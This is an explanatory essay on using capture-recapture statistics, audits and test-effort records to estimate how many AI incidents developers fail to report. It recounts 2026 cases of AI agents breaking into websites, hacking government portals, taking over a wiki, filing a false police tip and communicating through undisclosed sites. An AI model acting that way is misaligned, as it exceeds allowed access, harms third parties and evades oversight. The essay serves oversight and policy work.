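Biologists developed capture-recapture estimation to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half the population. Similarly, we can estimate the share of all incidents that developers reported by taking the incidents that outsiders reported and finding what share of them developers reported too.

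Suppose developers report 30 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20, and 12 are on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the outsiders' 20, or 60 percent. If they reported 60 percent of all incidents, then about 50 occurred:

total = developers' reports × outsiders' finds / incidents on both lists = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents, so about 12 are on neither. The authority then tightens its restrictions, and developers report only 18 incidents the next year. The outsiders' list can show whether it is more likely that fewer incidents occurred or that developers reported a smaller share of them.

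| | Before | After, if developers are hiding more | After, if fewer incidents occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Outsiders find | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| On both lists | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 72 | 31 |
| Estimated share that developers reported | 60% | 25% | 58% |

In *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, the Norwegian researchers Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022) checked the method against other records of workplace deaths from 2000 to 2003. The law required employers to report these deaths, but the labor inspectorate's register contained only 171. Comparing that register with death certificates gave an estimate of 246 deaths, and comparing it with compensation records gave 265. When the researchers combined four registers, they found 246 deaths. The true number may be higher, because 58 of those deaths were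 in only one register and a fifth register might have added more.

Matching the lists is harder for AI incidents than for deaths. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that two researchers found 15,000 edits on the wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, which could be counted as one incident or many. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called the episode an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behavior. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that public databases also differ in how they define and group incidents. Missed matches make developers look more secretive than they are. If the authority missed two of the 12 matches in the first year, it would estimate 60 incidents and a reported share of 50 percent.

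### How the lists influence each other

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second, which is rarely true. *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (Banks, Couzens and Planty, 2015) compared two federal lists of killings by American police and estimated that 28 percent of the killings were on neither. Ball and Lum argue in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that the real figure is probably much higher. Many states found cases for one of the lists only through the media, and a death that attracted reporters was probably more likely to reach the other list too. This increases the overlap, so the estimated total is too low and reporting looks more complete than it is.

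AI incidents have the same problem, because both sides can see a break-in at another company but may both miss a failure inside a developer's own systems. Suppose that in the first year of the example, there were 30 more incidents that left no evidence outside the companies, and developers reported none of them. The true total would be 80, and developers would have reported 37.5 percent of incidents instead of 60 percent. Outside databases also depend on media coverage and over-represent large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

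One disclosure can also lead to another. The Center for AI Safety says that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records and found break-ins, and Meta then found one too. An authority could reduce this effect by keeping new reports confidential for a few weeks, so that outsiders search without knowing what developers have reported.

The authority can also overestimate how much developers hide. Researchers who look specifically for undisclosed incidents may leave out those a developer has already admitted, which makes the overlap between the researchers' records and the developers' reports too small. The authority should ask researchers to record every incident they find, including those already disclosed.

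A severe restriction could create the most troublesome bias by leading developers to report mainly the incidents that outsiders would probably discover anyway. Suppose 50 incidents still occur after the rules tighten and outsiders still find 20. Developers report 18, and 12 of those are also on the outsiders' list. The authority would estimate 30 incidents and a reported share of 60 percent, the same share as before, although developers had reported only 36 percent. The authority could suspect the error because outsiders still found 20 incidents. If the total had fallen from 50 to 30 and outsiders had searched equally hard, they should have found about 12. An authority could pay a team to repeat the same searches every year to make changes in the outsiders' count easier to interpret.

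A third list would help to detect these biases. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six outside groups found more than 10 previously undisclosed websites that the agents had used to communicate. But investigators read each other's work, so their findings are not six independent lists. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* describes how researchers handled a similar problem with death records by merging two closely connected sources into one. An AI authority could merge the six groups' findings and use reports from victims as the third list.

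### What small numbers can show

With so few incidents, chance strongly affects the estimates. *Hepatitis A surveillance* gives a standard formula that corrects for small samples and produces a 95 percent range. In the example, the range for the total is about 38 to 61 in the first year. In the second year, it is 33 to 100 if developers are hiding more and 23 to 39 if fewer incidents occur. (Where the formula gives a lower end below the number of incidents already known, the range starts at the known number.) The authority therefore could not be confident that incidents had risen from 50 to 72.

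The fall in the reported share from 60 to 25 percent is stronger evidence, but a change at least this large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time if the true share had stayed the same. Kwon, Song and Kim, in *Estimation of Cases of Work-Related Asthma Using Capture-Recapture Methods*, made estimates for subgroups only when at least seven cases overlapped. By that standard, an overlap of five is too small to rely on.

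An average can also hide differences between types of incident. In Sweden, under-reporting of workplace injuries was 50 percent higher among workers in insecure jobs than among workers in standard ones, according to *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*. Frontier developers might likewise keep reporting minor incidents while hiding the few that could lead to a halt. Grave incidents would be too few for a separate estimate, so the authority would have to investigate how each one came to light.

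### Who first revealed the 2026 incidents

For each main incident, the table shows who first raised it outside the company responsible. It draws mainly on Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, and counts related break-ins as one incident.

| Who raised it first | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic's first three break-ins; Meta's break-in; Anthropic's January break-in; OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal; unexpected activity by OpenAI's agents on US securities and census websites; Anthropic's false police tip and visa applications | 6 |
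| Outside researchers | The German wiki; attacks on other Australian agencies, a US data site and a university; an attempted hack of a US Education Department website | 3 |
| The victim | Hugging Face | 1 |
| A government tester | Claude Mythos 5's actions during a British test | 1 |
| Journalists | Gemini's three break-ins | 1 |

Developers reported first in half of these cases, but that share depends on how one counts. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach privately, and the prime minister made it public two weeks later. Counting each of the 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page separately would make developers look much more forthcoming. The table leaves out attempted hacks of a Canadian government website because Transluce, the research group that found them, could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

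The tally cannot replace a capture-recapture estimate, because it doesn't show what each side would have found alone. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI had not yet realized that its agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack if Hugging Face hadn't.

A company may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know about it. Stan reports that OpenAI knew about the wiki and had not disclosed it. But *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not know the extent of its agents' activity. Transluce found strong evidence of hacking attempts as early as March, while OpenAI had disclosed no suspicious activity before May. Milder restrictions might persuade a company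 to disclose the incidents it knows about, but it needs better monitoring to find the ones it has missed.

### Signs of weaker testing and slower reporting

Capture-recapture works only for incidents that outsiders can find. Outsiders usually can't find a dangerous test result on an unreleased model, so the authority has to monitor how developers test.

The authority should first record the number of tests and the effort behind each, such as hours, computing power and attempts. If developers' dangerous findings fall from 30 to 18 while the number of tests falls from 300 to 180, one test in ten still reveals a danger. The decline reflects less testing and provides no evidence of safer models. The authority should also record tests that developers stop early, and have outside evaluators repeat a sample of tests with a fixed amount of effort.

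Incident counts need a similar adjustment for how much developers use their models. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorized actions on the internet in 10 of 122 cybersecurity challenges, according to Live in the Future (2026). If the institute ran the same challenges on a later model, it could compare the two rates. A count alone might double only because someone ran twice as many tests.

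Scores just below a threshold deserve attention too. Suppose a score of 70 leads to staged access, and 12 models score between 65 and 69 while only three score between 70 and 74. If a model were equally likely to fall in either range, 12 or more of the 15 would land in the lower one about 2 percent of the time. The developers may have tested weakly, or they may have made their models safer to avoid the restriction. Repeating the tests would show which, because a weakly tested model will tend to score higher the second time.

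#### Delays

The authority should measure how long developers take to discover an incident separately from how long they then take to report it. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal on June 18, and the company told Australia on September 10. Fischer and Presta describe a month's wait between discovery and report, so discovery took nearly eight weeks. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the attack ended, and disclosed it on July 21. If the wait between discovery and report grows after restrictions tighten, developers may be reluctant to report, whereas a longer wait before discovery suggests poor monitoring.

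Late discoveries also make recent months look safer than they were. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes using past delays to correct recent counts. If only half of incidents usually become known within three months, and nine are known from the latest quarter, then about 18 probably occurred.

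#### Random audits

A random audit gives the authority a second list of incidents, which developers cannot influence by choosing what to report. Inspectors pick weeks or projects at random, search the logs, and check whether the developer reported what they find. By contrast, Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR staff members were investigating a known incident when they spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on the week of the Hugging Face attack (Redwood Research, 2026). Their work could explain that attack, but it could not show how often agents misbehaved in weeks that nobody examined.

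Inspectors would need software to search all the logs from the periods they choose, because a random sample could easily miss rare incidents. If Anthropic's first three break-ins each occurred in only one of the 141,000 test runs it reviewed, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 percent chance of including any of them. Inspectors should also sample the riskiest tests more heavily.

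### When to soften a restriction and when to look harder

An authority that receives fewer reports should normally audit before it changes a restriction. An audit is useful whether developers have become safer or more secretive, but softening a restriction that was working would expose the public to more danger.

If the audit confirms that developers are hiding more, the authority can estimate whether the tougher step is still worthwhile. Suppose it replaced added safeguards, which remove 50 percent of the risk, with staged access, which removes 80 percent. It used to know of 38 of about 50 incidents, so safeguards removed roughly 38 percent of the total risk. Staged access removes about 37 percent if the authority now knows of 33 out of 72 incidents, slightly less than safeguards did, and about 60 percent if it knows of 23 out of 31. These estimates assume that all incidents are equally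 dangerous and that the authority restricts the model in every case it knows about.

The case for softening a restriction is strongest when developers knew about the incidents they didn't report, when reports fell mainly for the kinds of finding that lead to the tougher restriction, and when a milder one would contain most of the danger. The authority could try the milder restriction on one kind of finding first and leave the others unchanged for comparison. Researchers used measles reports as a similar comparison to interpret changes in meningitis reports in Africa.

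In other cases, the authority should strengthen detection instead:

- If developers did not know about the incidents, it should require better monitoring.
- If they are running fewer or weaker tests, it should set a minimum standard and have outsiders repeat some of the tests.
- If only one company's reported share has fallen, it should inspect that company before relaxing the rules for everyone.
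- If a hidden danger could kill thousands of people, a milder step may leave too much risk even if every developer reports, so the authority should spend more on inspectors and protection for employees who come forward.

Developers could also withhold reports to get milder restrictions if the authority softened them whenever reports fell. Reserving milder restrictions for findings that developers report themselves would weaken this incentive.
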